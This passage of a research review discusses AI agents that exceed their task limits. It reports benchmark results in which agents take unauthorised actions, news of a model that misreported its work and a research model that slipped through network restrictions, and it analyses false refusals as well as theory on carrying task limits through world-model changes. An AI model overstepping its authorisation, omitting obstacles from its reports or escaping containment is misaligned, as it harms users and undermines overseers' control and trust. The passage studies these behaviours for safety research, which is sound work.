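| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, while OpenHands did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, so its lower rates don't seem to come from doing less work. The researchers left out its runs that timed out, but even if all 12 such runs with GLM-4.6 had been overeager, its rate would have been 6.8%, about half of Claude Code's.

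The 27.7% figure seems less reliable than the others. The study reports that 8.8% of this combination's 500 runs triggered a critical trap, which would be 44 runs. But it lists only 14 critical traps in total, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Without this combination, the highest rate for a permissive product is 16.9%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI, which is still well above any rate in OpenHands.

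The researchers switched off confirmation prompts so that the agents, including OpenHands, could run unattended. The results therefore can't show whether asking a person solves much of the problem, as the theory of queries would suggest. OpenHands may have done better because its standard instructions make a model more hesitant, or for some other reason that a comparison of whole products can't identify.

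OpenHands also did worse on cleanup than its average suggests. It overstepped in 20% of cleanup runs, compared with 8% for Claude Code, 9.3% for Codex CLI and 36% for Gemini CLI. These figures come from only 25 scenarios, and the products ran different mixes of models. Still, a product's average across 24 kinds of overstepping isn't a reliable guide to how it will clear old files.

### How reliable the count is

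An agent can change files without typing a command, so a log of commands alone would miss some actions. OverEager-Bench intercepts commands, reads each product's own record of its actions, and compares the folder before and after the run. It then checks these records against each trap's fixed rules. Because no language model judges the result, other researchers can recheck old runs with new rules.

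Two people reviewed 50 of the runs. One called 15 of them overeager and the other 19, and they agreed on 88%. Some agreement would happen by luck. With those rates, two people answering at random would agree on 0.30 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.62, or about 55% of runs. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

κ = (0.88 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548) ≈ 0.73

The two people agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The fixed rules flagged 25 runs as overeager, and the human verdict matched for 19 of them, or 76%.

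The six false alarms all came from one type of scenario, in which a file changes after the agent checks it and before the agent acts. Such false alarms inflate the permissive products' rates but not OpenHands's, because OpenHands never triggered these traps. In a repeat of the Claude Code test with GLM-4.6, this type accounted for 11 of the 62 overeager runs. Leaving out all 11 would lower the rate from 12.4% to 10.2%, which doesn't change the comparison with OpenHands.

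The study also reports that the rules missed nothing the reviewers found, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reviewers had little chance of spotting an action for which nobody had written a trap. They saw only the start of the request, the verdict and a list of the traps triggered, not the full record of what the agent had done.

### When the goal is on the wrong side of the limit

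*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026) states a limit and makes it impossible to succeed without crossing it. Its 30 tasks are built around penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to look for weaknesses in the client's own systems. The client sets out what the tester may touch, and going further can be a breach of contract or a crime.

In one task, an agent has an ordinary helpdesk account and must check whether that account can read a code in a restricted ticket. The agent may try to open the ticket but may not change its owner. The account can't open the ticket, so the agent could get the code only by changing the owner. The agent should try what the client allows, then stop and report that the attempt failed.

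Every task has such a code, which the agent can't guess. If an agent that has a written limit submits the code, it must have crossed the limit. Let M be 1 if the agent submits the code and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if any of its actions crossed the limit. Then

M ≤ Y

because an agent can cross the limit without ever getting the code. The share of runs with M = 1 is therefore the lowest the true violation rate could be.

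To find the other violations, a language model with search tools reads the full record of each run in which the agent didn't submit the code. It has to identify the action that broke a rule and the rule it broke. Caldwell and colleagues estimate the violation rate as

m + (1 − m)q

where m is the share of runs that end with the code, and q is the share of the remaining runs in which the judge finds a violation. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 submitted the code in 17 of its 180 runs with a limit, and the judge found violations in 37 of the other 163. That makes 54 of 180, a violation rate of 30% and an adherence rate of 70%.

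In 1,440 runs with a limit, across eight models, submitted codes proved 227 violations and the judge found 331 more. In 46 of those 331 runs, the agent obtained the code through a forbidden action but did not submit it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognise that they had gone out of scope, then look for a permitted way to get the same result until they ran out of turns. A test that checked only the final answer would have counted these runs as obedient.

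### Capability and adherence

Caldwell and colleagues also ran every task without a limit to measure how often each model could complete it. The table shows the two scores separately, along with adherence corrected for the judge's mistakes.

| Model | Completed the task with no limit | Kept the limit | Kept the limit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
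| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 42.8% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 60.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% | 66.9% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 75.6% | 83.5% |

Trinity Large Thinking kept the limit most often, but it completed only 12.2% of the tasks when it had no limit. It may have stayed within the limit because it rarely got far enough to exceed it. A single score would make such a weak model look safe. Opus 4.8 gives better evidence of restraint, because it was the most capable of the eight models and still kept the limit about twice as often as Sonnet 4.6.

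The separate scores still don't measure false refusals. An agent that gave up whenever it saw a written limit would keep every limit and could still have a high capability score, because the capability runs have no limit. ScopeBench can't penalise this, since none of its tasks with a limit has a permitted solution. Similarly, a robot that never moved in the Lavaland experiments would have scored perfectly on safety. OverEager-Bench is better here because all its tasks have a safe solution and it reports how many tasks the agents completed.

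The correction in the last column comes from a separate check. An expert read 100 runs without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. Half were runs in which the judge had found a violation, and the expert agreed about 36 of those 50. The expert found no violations in the other half. From this, Caldwell and colleagues estimate that the judge wrongly flags about 9.5% of the runs that stay in scope. For Opus 4.8, the corrected share of violations among the runs without a submitted code is

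(0.227 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.146

which raises its adherence from 70.0% to 77.4%. The correction assumes that the judge never misses a violation. Finding none in 50 runs fits that, but it would also be unsurprising if the judge missed a violation in up to about 6% of the runs it passed.

### Why the violation rates are high

ScopeBench's violation rates range from about 13% to 66%, but agents would probably cross limits less often in ordinary work. Most real tasks have a permitted solution, and an agent that finds it has no reason to look further. For example, an agent that found a permitted solution to 90% of its tasks and broke the rules in 30% of the others would break them in 3% of tasks overall. Caldwell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound.

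That description assumes agents behave the same way with real clients. The ScopeBench tasks look like a familiar kind of security exercise in which players search for hidden codes, so an agent may recognise that it is being tested. It might then be more careful, or treat the limits as part of a game. Caldwell and colleagues can't tell which effect is larger. They also count a run as a violation whether the agent made one failed forbidden request or did serious damage.

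Stating limits more clearly doesn't seem to be an easy way to prevent violations. Of the runs with a limit, half gave it in a short, casual message and half in a formal document with numbered rules. Violation rates for the two formats did not differ significantly when results from all eight models were combined, though 30 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Sonnet 4.6 was tested in both benchmarks, and its results varied widely with the setting. It overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a reported 27.7% in Claude Code, and 65.6% on ScopeBench, so none of these numbers alone measures how well it respects limits in general.

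### Letting users write the rules

If agents can't reliably work out limits or keep them, people could set rules in advance and let software enforce them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day that included email, a trip to the airport and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

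Yan compared three arrangements. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight go ahead and sent the other ten to the user. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

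| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Users write rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustments for the particular actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people who had a model's help with review. The 14.5-point gap was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

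The 35 participants wrote 140 rules. Of these, 114 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the user each time, 16 were "never" rules, and 10 were "allow" rules. The assistant tried to overreach 245 times in this group. "Ask" rules sent 199 of those attempts to the user, who approved 133. "Allow" rules let another 15 through automatically, and "never" rules blocked 31.

Broad categories explain some of this. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. But every attempt to read private data that day was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing useful. Even so, 23 people chose "ask" for private data and only 10 chose "never". The people who chose "ask" were setting a rule for cases they hadn't seen yet, and keeping the choice open probably seemed reasonable.

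It is harder to explain why people who wrote rules then approved so much. A partial explanation is that cautious people may have chosen "never", so that only more permissive people received the questions. But even if we count all 35 people, including those with "never" rules, the assistant still got to read private messages in 19 cases (54%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) among people who approved every action. People may also feel that they have already been careful once they have written a rule, but this is a guess, because Yan's experiment can't identify the cause.

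It is also unclear what counts as overreach. The task scope includes whatever the person who set the task would accept, so a user who approves the lounge pass has arguably brought it into scope. Yan instead judges each action by the original request. The approvals do not reliably show what people really wanted, because approval of the same seven actions varied a lot with the arrangement. Outcomes under people's own rules also matched their earlier stated preferences no better than outcomes with a model's help did.

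The model reviewer inferred the limits well. It sent all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with only three necessary ones. People then approved 46.1% of the overreach it had caught, so the weak point on this small set of actions was the users' decisions.

Yan's study has other limits. It simulated a single day, with no real money or messages. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. The experiment used categories that Yan had checked by hand, while a working system would have to decide which rule covers each of an agent's tools.

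When Yan had a language model classify tools from their descriptions, a simulated "never" rule let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the first rate to 11% but raised the second to 7%, which is the usual tradeoff between false acceptances and false refusals. Asking the user also prevents harm only if the user answers well.

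### A model that OpenAI held back

Difficulty staying in scope has also delayed a commercial product. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that during OpenAI's own testing, the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation".

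According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying in scope. An agent that tries to get past every obstacle will sometimes get past one that somebody put there on purpose. Training against either this fault or stopping early can make the other worse unless the agent can tell deliberate obstacles from the rest.

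The problem extended beyond one unreleased model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Mint also reports that on 20 September a separate research model, which was meant to work offline, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

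On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had by then resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A network block is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent inferring or keeping a limit, but it works only if it has no gaps. It also can't help a user whose password file is on the same disk as the junk files.

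OpenAI tests whether a model obeys restrictions before releasing it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this, with separate tests of whether the model respects warnings and automatic review. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI was investigating why. These omissions matter because a user who never hears about an obstacle can't tell whether the agent stayed within its task limits when dealing with it.

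GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score means that developers are falling behind. This seems especially plausible for task limits, because a model that recognises a test can keep to the limits there and ignore them on real tasks. But a model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and researchers would need to compare its behaviour in tests and on real tasks to find out.

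### Testing the proposals themselves

We can't tell from these results whether conservative concept learning or inverse reward design works. OverEager-Bench compares finished products, which differ in their instructions and tools. ScopeBench gives every model the same tools, but the models differ in their training, so neither comparison isolates the method an agent uses to infer the limits of its task. OpenHands behaved rather like a conservative agent, but nobody knows what rule it used for "junk", or whether it had one. If an agent deletes the login details, the benchmark records the deletion but not whether the agent recognised what it was deleting.

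Researchers could test conservative concept learning by giving the same model the same approved deletions and changing only how it generalises from them. One version would use the simplest rule that fits, and the other would delete a file only if every reasonable rule that fits would allow it. They could then count the wrongly deleted files and leftover junk for both versions. If the conservative version lost fewer valuable files without leaving much more junk, the improvement would have to come from the method.

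Inverse reward design needs a different experiment, because a request to tidy a folder isn't a reward function and comes with no record of the situations its author had in mind. People could write reward functions for one set of folders, and agents could work on another set with kinds of file those people had never seen. The experiment would compare an agent that followed the written reward literally with one that treated it as evidence of what its writer wanted, with both using the same planner. It would also test whether real designers choose rewards the way the theory assumes.

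Both experiments would face a problem that *Overeager Coding Agents* acknowledges in its own method, which works only when researchers can list the limits before a run. For example, somebody had to think of the login details to write a trap for them. But conservative agents are attractive mainly because they might avoid dangers that nobody thought of, such as the poisons missing from the burrito examples. Researchers could get closer to testing this by having one group choose the examples that the agent learns from and another write the traps without seeing those examples.

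## What happens to each boundary when the world model becomes finer

Both the person who writes the traps for such an experiment and the agent have to sort the files into categories. An agent that learns will eventually improve its categories. It might describe files by age and size at first and later consider their contents too, or start with the weight and temperature of a burrito and then learn to measure toxins. When one category splits into several, the agent has to apply a boundary to distinctions that nobody had in mind when they drew it.

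The easiest course is to leave the boundary alone. Let B be the set of coarse states that it accepts, and let φ again be the map from fine states to coarse ones. The unchanged boundary accepts a fine state s* whenever

φ(s*) ∈ B

so it accepts every fine variant of anything it accepted before. Suppose a rule accepts burritos that weigh 250 to 400 g and are between 55 and 70 °C. A 300 g burrito at 60 °C passes whether it contains no toxin or a lethal dose, because φ keeps the weight and temperature and drops the toxin.

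The rule accepts exactly the same burritos as before, but the AI can now plan with the new distinction. Suppose a preservative that is poisonous in large amounts makes burritos keep longer. The AI can set out to add more of it only once it has a category for it. It can then keep adding it as long as that saves money, and the burrito will still have the right weight and temperature.

### Translating a goal into a new model

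*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) gives a procedure for translating a goal from one model to another. An *ontology* here is the agent's model of what exists, and a crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal has no clear meaning. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

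A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal through the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. But de Blanc wanted a goal about the world itself, as Taylor and colleagues did in their sandwich example.

His method translates states instead. The agent builds a map φ from states in the new model to states in the old one, and gives each new state s the utility U(φ(s)), where U is the utility function on the old model. The refinement map runs in the same direction, but φ can be uncertain. If φ sends a new state to either of two old states with probability 0.5 each, the new state gets the average of their utilities.

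To find φ, the agent also builds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, and adjusts both until each model can stand in for the other. It should be able to start in a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The agent therefore minimises

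Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new models' predictions about action x, and A₀ and A₁ are their predictions about the sensors. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they match. (The formula in the paper has extra factors in the two sensor terms, but matrices of those sizes can't be multiplied together. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

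The test case was an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. It can move left or right, it can see when it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten runs of a simple search gave this translation:

| Location in the new model | Matching location in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
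| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. That goal is easy to translate because the agent can see the end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand at old location 2, the translation would give new location 2 a utility of 1 and location 3 about 0.5, so location 3 would count as half inside the task.

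The method also loses the new detail. If the agent translates new location 3 into the old model and back, it gets location 3 with a probability of only about 0.28 and otherwise almost always gets one of the neighbours. That matters little in a corridor, but a task limit may depend on the detail that the old model lacked.

The map depends only on how states behave, so the agent can't use it to learn whether a user would accept them. The password file takes up space, sits unopened and disappears when the agent deletes it, as the old model predicts for an old file. The best translation of "password file" is therefore "old file", and deleting it has the same value as deleting an old file did before. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, impractical for large models and a way of opening the subject, and he didn't settle what an agent should do when its sensors change.

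### Diamonds and ghosts

Yudkowsky calls the wider difficulty *ontology identification*, and illustrates it with an AI that has to make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and the AI later discovers nuclear physics. It has to find carbon in the new model, where the obvious match is any nucleus with six protons, and then decide whether carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the programmers defined diamond in terms of whole atoms, without reference to neutrons.

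The physics may settle the match, but not whether the programmers should be happy with carbon-14 diamonds. Yudkowsky compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters morally. People can agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree, because they formed their idea of a person from whole human beings.

An AI that can't adopt a new model may behave more strangely. If it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation for nuclear experiments may be a giant computer, built of such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds it the results. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer. It could ask its programmers for help, unless its definition of "programmer" also depended on indivisible atoms. Yudkowsky expects the problem to arise long before an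 AI discovers new physics, because finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds is enough to cause it.

In these cases a single agent changes its model, but a limited task involves two models from the start, because the user sets the limit using one and the AI applies it using another. John Wentworth examined this in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly care about things they infer and don't observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. These are *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain observations, and some of them may correspond to nothing in the world. If a person wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that uses the person's model will be wrong about the world, while an AI that uses its own model will find nothing in it that the person's wish refers to.

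Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the difficulty, because they rank what they can see. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds. The person gives a low rank to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but overlooks killings that no picture shows. The AI may conclude that the person prefers unreported killings. Its model distinguishes a peaceful world from one with hidden killings, but the person ranks the two alike.

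A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem*, who notes its similarity to de Blanc's work, suggests building in the translation beforehand. The designer defines the reward r in a coarse model. The AI may then consider any finer model that comes with a map ι back to the coarse one, provided that predicting and then translating gives the same answer as translating and then predicting. The reward of a fine state s is r(ι(s)). The coarse model has to leave many of its probabilities open, or too few real worlds would fit it.

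This way, the AI would not have to search for a translation after every discovery. But r(ι(s)) is the same for every fine variant of a coarse state, so the toxic burrito gets the same reward as the safe one. The goal stays meaningful, but someone who wanted to exclude the toxin would first have to represent it in the coarse model.

### Categories that survive translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains its category. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with entirely different latent variables. Alice's latent variable is sure to be computable from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when it meets two conditions:

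- *Mediation:* once you know the latent variable, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy:* you can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ describe two well-separated parts of the gas, you can determine the temperature from either part. Once you know the temperature, the detailed motion in one part gives you no more information about the other.

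The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent variable has to explain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes the temperature, because each of them reveals it, so Bob's latent variable must contain the temperature. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. Alice's latent variable can therefore be computed from every possible choice of Bob's only if it can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

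The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches have the same majority about 98% of the time. Either batch therefore nearly determines whether the majority is heads, and so does the coin's bias, which another agent might use to explain the flips.

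This gives some support to the hope that an AI and its user will share categories. Wentworth and Lorell add that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But they point out that a natural latent doesn't always exist, even approximately. The guarantee covers only observations about which both models make the same predictions, whereas an AI usually adopts a finer model because it predicts something better. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes this line of work for big gaps and for too much hand-waving when it connects the mathematics to examples. "Burrito" and "junk file" are messier categories than temperature.

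Even a perfect translation of a concept into a finer world model doesn't determine which variants of it the user would accept. If a user asks for a room at 20 °C, an AI with a far more detailed model of the air can still identify rooms at that temperature, but they include a room full of carbon monoxide.

### When one rule becomes several

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong proposed treating a change in an AI's world model as a warning. One of his examples of *model splintering*, taken from Yudkowsky, is a factory that sorts smooth red cubes from furry blue eggs. An AI gets a reward for each red object it sorts correctly. Its world model then expands to include shape and texture as well as colour. The AI could now calculate its reward by counting red objects, cubes or smooth objects, and all three would give the same total for everything it has sorted so far.

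So far nothing has gone wrong, because the rules still agree on every object in the factory. Then a furry red cube arrives. It counts if the rule is "red" or "cube" but not if the rule is "smooth". The reward has splintered, meaning that several simple versions of it fit the original situations but disagree about the new one. The AI should then become cautious or ask a person.

Armstrong's test treats the toxic burrito differently from de Blanc's translation, which tries to give every new state a value. The test compares rules only on the situations the AI was trained in. If none of the sample burritos contained a toxin, both "the right weight and temperature" and "the right weight and temperature, with no toxin" fit the samples. The two rules disagree about a toxic burrito, so the AI has a reason to stop. This disagreement is also a better guide to when the AI should be cautious than a fixed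 level of pessimism.

The order of learning can hide the ambiguity. Suppose the AI still sees only colour when it moves to a warehouse where colour and shape are unrelated. It would naturally extend its reward by continuing to count red objects. If it later learns about shape and checks only its latest rule, it finds no ambiguity, because that rule is clearly about red objects. It would find the ambiguity by going back to the original examples, which "cube" fits equally well. An agent therefore has to keep its first examples and compare each new model with them. Otherwise, a series of reasonable small steps can settle the ambiguity without anyone having said whether colour or shape mattered.

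The definition depends on what counts as a simple rule. "All red objects except this one" also fits the factory's records, and if the AI considers such rules, its reward splinters every time an object arrives. But some odd exceptions are correct. If the factory keeps one cube and one egg in a display case for visitors, the AI shouldn't sort them, and it will miss this if it considers only simple rules about colour and shape.

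The agent also has to notice that its model has changed. AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability from some programs to others. It does the same after every observation, so its calculations don't distinguish this shift from any other. Many neural networks likewise keep a fixed structure and change only their weights, so there may be no obvious moment at which "old file" becomes two categories. The methods for setting task limits handle a split in very different ways, but they all require some way to detect it.

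### Measuring the old burritos again

On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests defining conservatism relative to the AI's current world model and concepts. A conservative learner should then redraw its boundary when its model changes, but it can do so only if it can describe the old examples in the new detail. For example, if the five approved burritos are in a freezer, someone can measure their toxin levels. But if people have eaten them and the only records are weights and temperatures, the learner has no toxin measurements to fit the new boundary to. The AI might still infer low levels from the diners' good health, which would rule out a lethal dose but perhaps not a slow poison.

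With the new measurements, the tightest box excludes high toxin levels without anyone having to show the AI a poisoned burrito. A finer world model can also correct an earlier mistake. The password file fell inside the rectangle of ages and sizes that the user had approved for deletion. If the agent also records whether each file is the only copy of something, and none of the approved files was, the password file falls outside the new box.

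The old approvals may not deserve this much trust. Suppose one of the five burritos turns out to contain 2 mg of a toxin that nobody knew about. The box will then accept any amount of the toxin up to 2 mg, because someone approved that burrito based on its weight and temperature.

Even accurate examples may be too few for the added detail. The following figures are an illustration and not a measurement of any system. Suppose the good burritos are a random sample and vary independently in d continuous features. For a single feature, a new good burrito falls outside the range of m examples only if its value is the highest or lowest of all m + 1, which has probability 2/(m + 1). The tightest box therefore accepts a new good burrito with probability

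((m − 1)/(m + 1))ᵈ

With 19 examples, this is 0.9ᵈ.

| Number of features | Good burritos accepted with 19 examples | Examples needed to accept 81% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 19 |
| 20 | 12% | About 190 |
| 50 | 0.5% | About 475 |

So an AI that began with weight and temperature and now measures 50 things would refuse nearly every good burrito, even though its users' preferences haven't changed. If the users can tell it that only 3 of the features matter, the share it accepts rises to 73%. Real features also tend to vary together, as a burrito's weight and volume do, which reduces the problem. But, as with the black beans, the examples don't show which features to ignore.

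### More rules on the list

A KWIK learner asks a question only when its rules give different answers. Any rule that uses only the old categories gives the same answer for every variant of an old case, so splitting a category produces no new questions, as with the museum tank, until someone adds rules that use the new detail.

The learner responds well when two rules fit its history but differ on a new case. For example, "delete old files" and "delete old files unless they contain a password" both fit a history with no files containing passwords. They give different answers for the first old file that contains one, so the learner asks.

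The learner also needs its old labels, because refining the world model can make a modified version of an eliminated rule fit them. Suppose the learner dropped "Soviet design or bright picture" because that rule accepted an American tank in the sun. If the finer model includes canvas covers, and that tank was the only one with a cover, then "Soviet design or bright picture, and no cover" fits every label. A learner that refined only its surviving rules would miss this rule.

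The price is the number of questions. As an illustration, suppose the learner discovers k new attributes, such as a missing engine or a canvas cover, and each may or may not rule a tank out. Every old rule then has two versions for each attribute, one that ignores it and one that refuses any tank with it. The number of rules can grow from N to N × 2ᵏ, so the limit on the number of questions becomes

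N × 2ᵏ − 1

With the four original tank rules, one new attribute raises this limit from 3 to 7, ten raise it to 4,095, and 20 raise it to about 4.2 million.

This is an upper limit for a learner that works from a plain list and takes cases as they come, so it may need far fewer questions. If it already knew the basic rule and could choose its cases, it could settle everything by asking about 20 acceptable tanks, each with a different new attribute. This works only if somebody can find or describe such tanks and if the attributes act separately. They might not, since a missing engine might matter only if the gun is missing too.

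### Two kinds of dirt

With inverse reward design, a split adds a weight to the reward. Alice's robot Rob could distinguish dirt, grass and lava, and its proxy reward in Lavaland gave 0.1 for each step on dirt. Suppose Rob learns to distinguish firm dirt from boggy dirt, and that every route across the test ground had firm and boggy dirt in a ratio of 9 to 1. These numbers are again only an illustration.

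If firm dirt is worth a and boggy dirt b, an average step on dirt in training was worth 0.9a + 0.1b. Alice's choice of proxy is evidence about this average but not about a and b separately. Weights of (0.1, 0.1) and (0.667, −5) both fit, since the first pair averages 0.1 and the second averages 0.9 × 0.667 − 0.1 × 5, which is also about 0.1. Every training route earns the same reward under both pairs, so both explain her choice equally well. Their rewards differ once Rob meets the two kinds of dirt in other proportions.

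| Ten steps on | Reward if the weights are (0.1, 0.1) | Reward if the weights are (0.667, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| The old mixture | 1 | 1 |
| Firm dirt | 1 | 6.67 |
| Boggy dirt | 1 | −50 |

A risk-averse Rob that considers both pairs of weights keeps out of the bog. But if its reward functions have only one weight for dirt, it is certain that every route earns 1, even if its world model predicts that it will sink. Rob sees the uncertainty only if the rewards it considers and its model of the ground both distinguish the two kinds of dirt. The raw numbers in Lavaland might reveal the difference automatically, but a classifier that labels both kinds "dirt" would hide it.

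The rare variant gets most of the uncertainty. If d is the difference b − a, then fixing the average at 0.1 gives

a = 0.1 − 0.1d  
b = 0.1 + 0.9d

so each extra point of difference moves the weight for boggy dirt nine times as far as the weight for firm dirt. This is useful for safety, because the variant that designers overlook is often the rare one.

As with lava, the prior determines how bad the bog might be, and so how far Rob will walk to avoid it. Training data with different proportions of boggy dirt would help. If Alice also tested a ground where half the dirt was boggy, and her choices there suggested the same average of 0.1, only the weights (0.1, 0.1) would fit both averages. But someone would have to know where the boggy dirt was, which after a refinement means going back to the test ground with better instruments.

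### Distinctions the user never made

An agent that models its user's intentions can often handle a split without any of this, because it can judge whether a new distinction matters to the purpose of the task. It would predict that the user wants to keep the password file but doesn't care about the difference between two kinds of junk.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx observes that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. He calls this the value generalization problem. A finer model makes this problem harder because each split adds distinctions the person has never acted on.

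For some distinctions, a person may have no preference for the AI to predict. Armstrong gives the example of an ancient Greek machine that Homer has told to increase people's honour. The concept of honour has since split into reputation, chastity, personal integrity and readiness for revenge, among other things. A perfect model of Homer might show that he valued all of these together and had no opinion about what to do when they conflict. Armstrong therefore separates cases where a person has a preference that the AI hasn't learned from cases where the preference itself is incomplete. Asking more questions can settle the first kind of case, but the second kind requires someone to make a decision.

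It may not be clear who should decide where the task's limit lies. Suppose the file-clearing agent finds private messages from a former colleague among the old files. The user asked for disk space and has never considered whether they have the right to delete such messages. The agent could ask the user, but the employer may have rules about records, and the former colleague may have the strongest claim. If the agent acts on its guess about what the user would say without asking, the agent has set the limit, and the user may never learn that there was a decision to make.

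Asking the user also works only if the user understands the distinction. *The Pointers Problem* notes that even the idea of genetic engineering might not fit into a premodern person's model of the world. An AI that explained it would refine the person's model along with its own, and the person would then answer with a changed view of the subject.

A model of the user can at least keep the number of questions small. Suppose the agent finds 40 kinds of old file and is confident about what the user would want for 36 of them, so it needs to ask about only four. If 5% of its confident predictions are wrong, it will mishandle about two kinds of file without asking, and one of those could include hundreds of files. The conservative learner would have left such files alone more often, but it would also have left much more junk in place.

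| Method | Source of the boundary | What it does with a split | Typical error | Help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rule or utility function | The old categories | Accepts every variant of what it accepted before | False acceptance | Someone to notice the split and redraw the rule |
| Conservative concept | Positive examples | Accepts only variants close to the examples, if it relearns | False refusal | Old examples measured in the new detail, and usually more of them |
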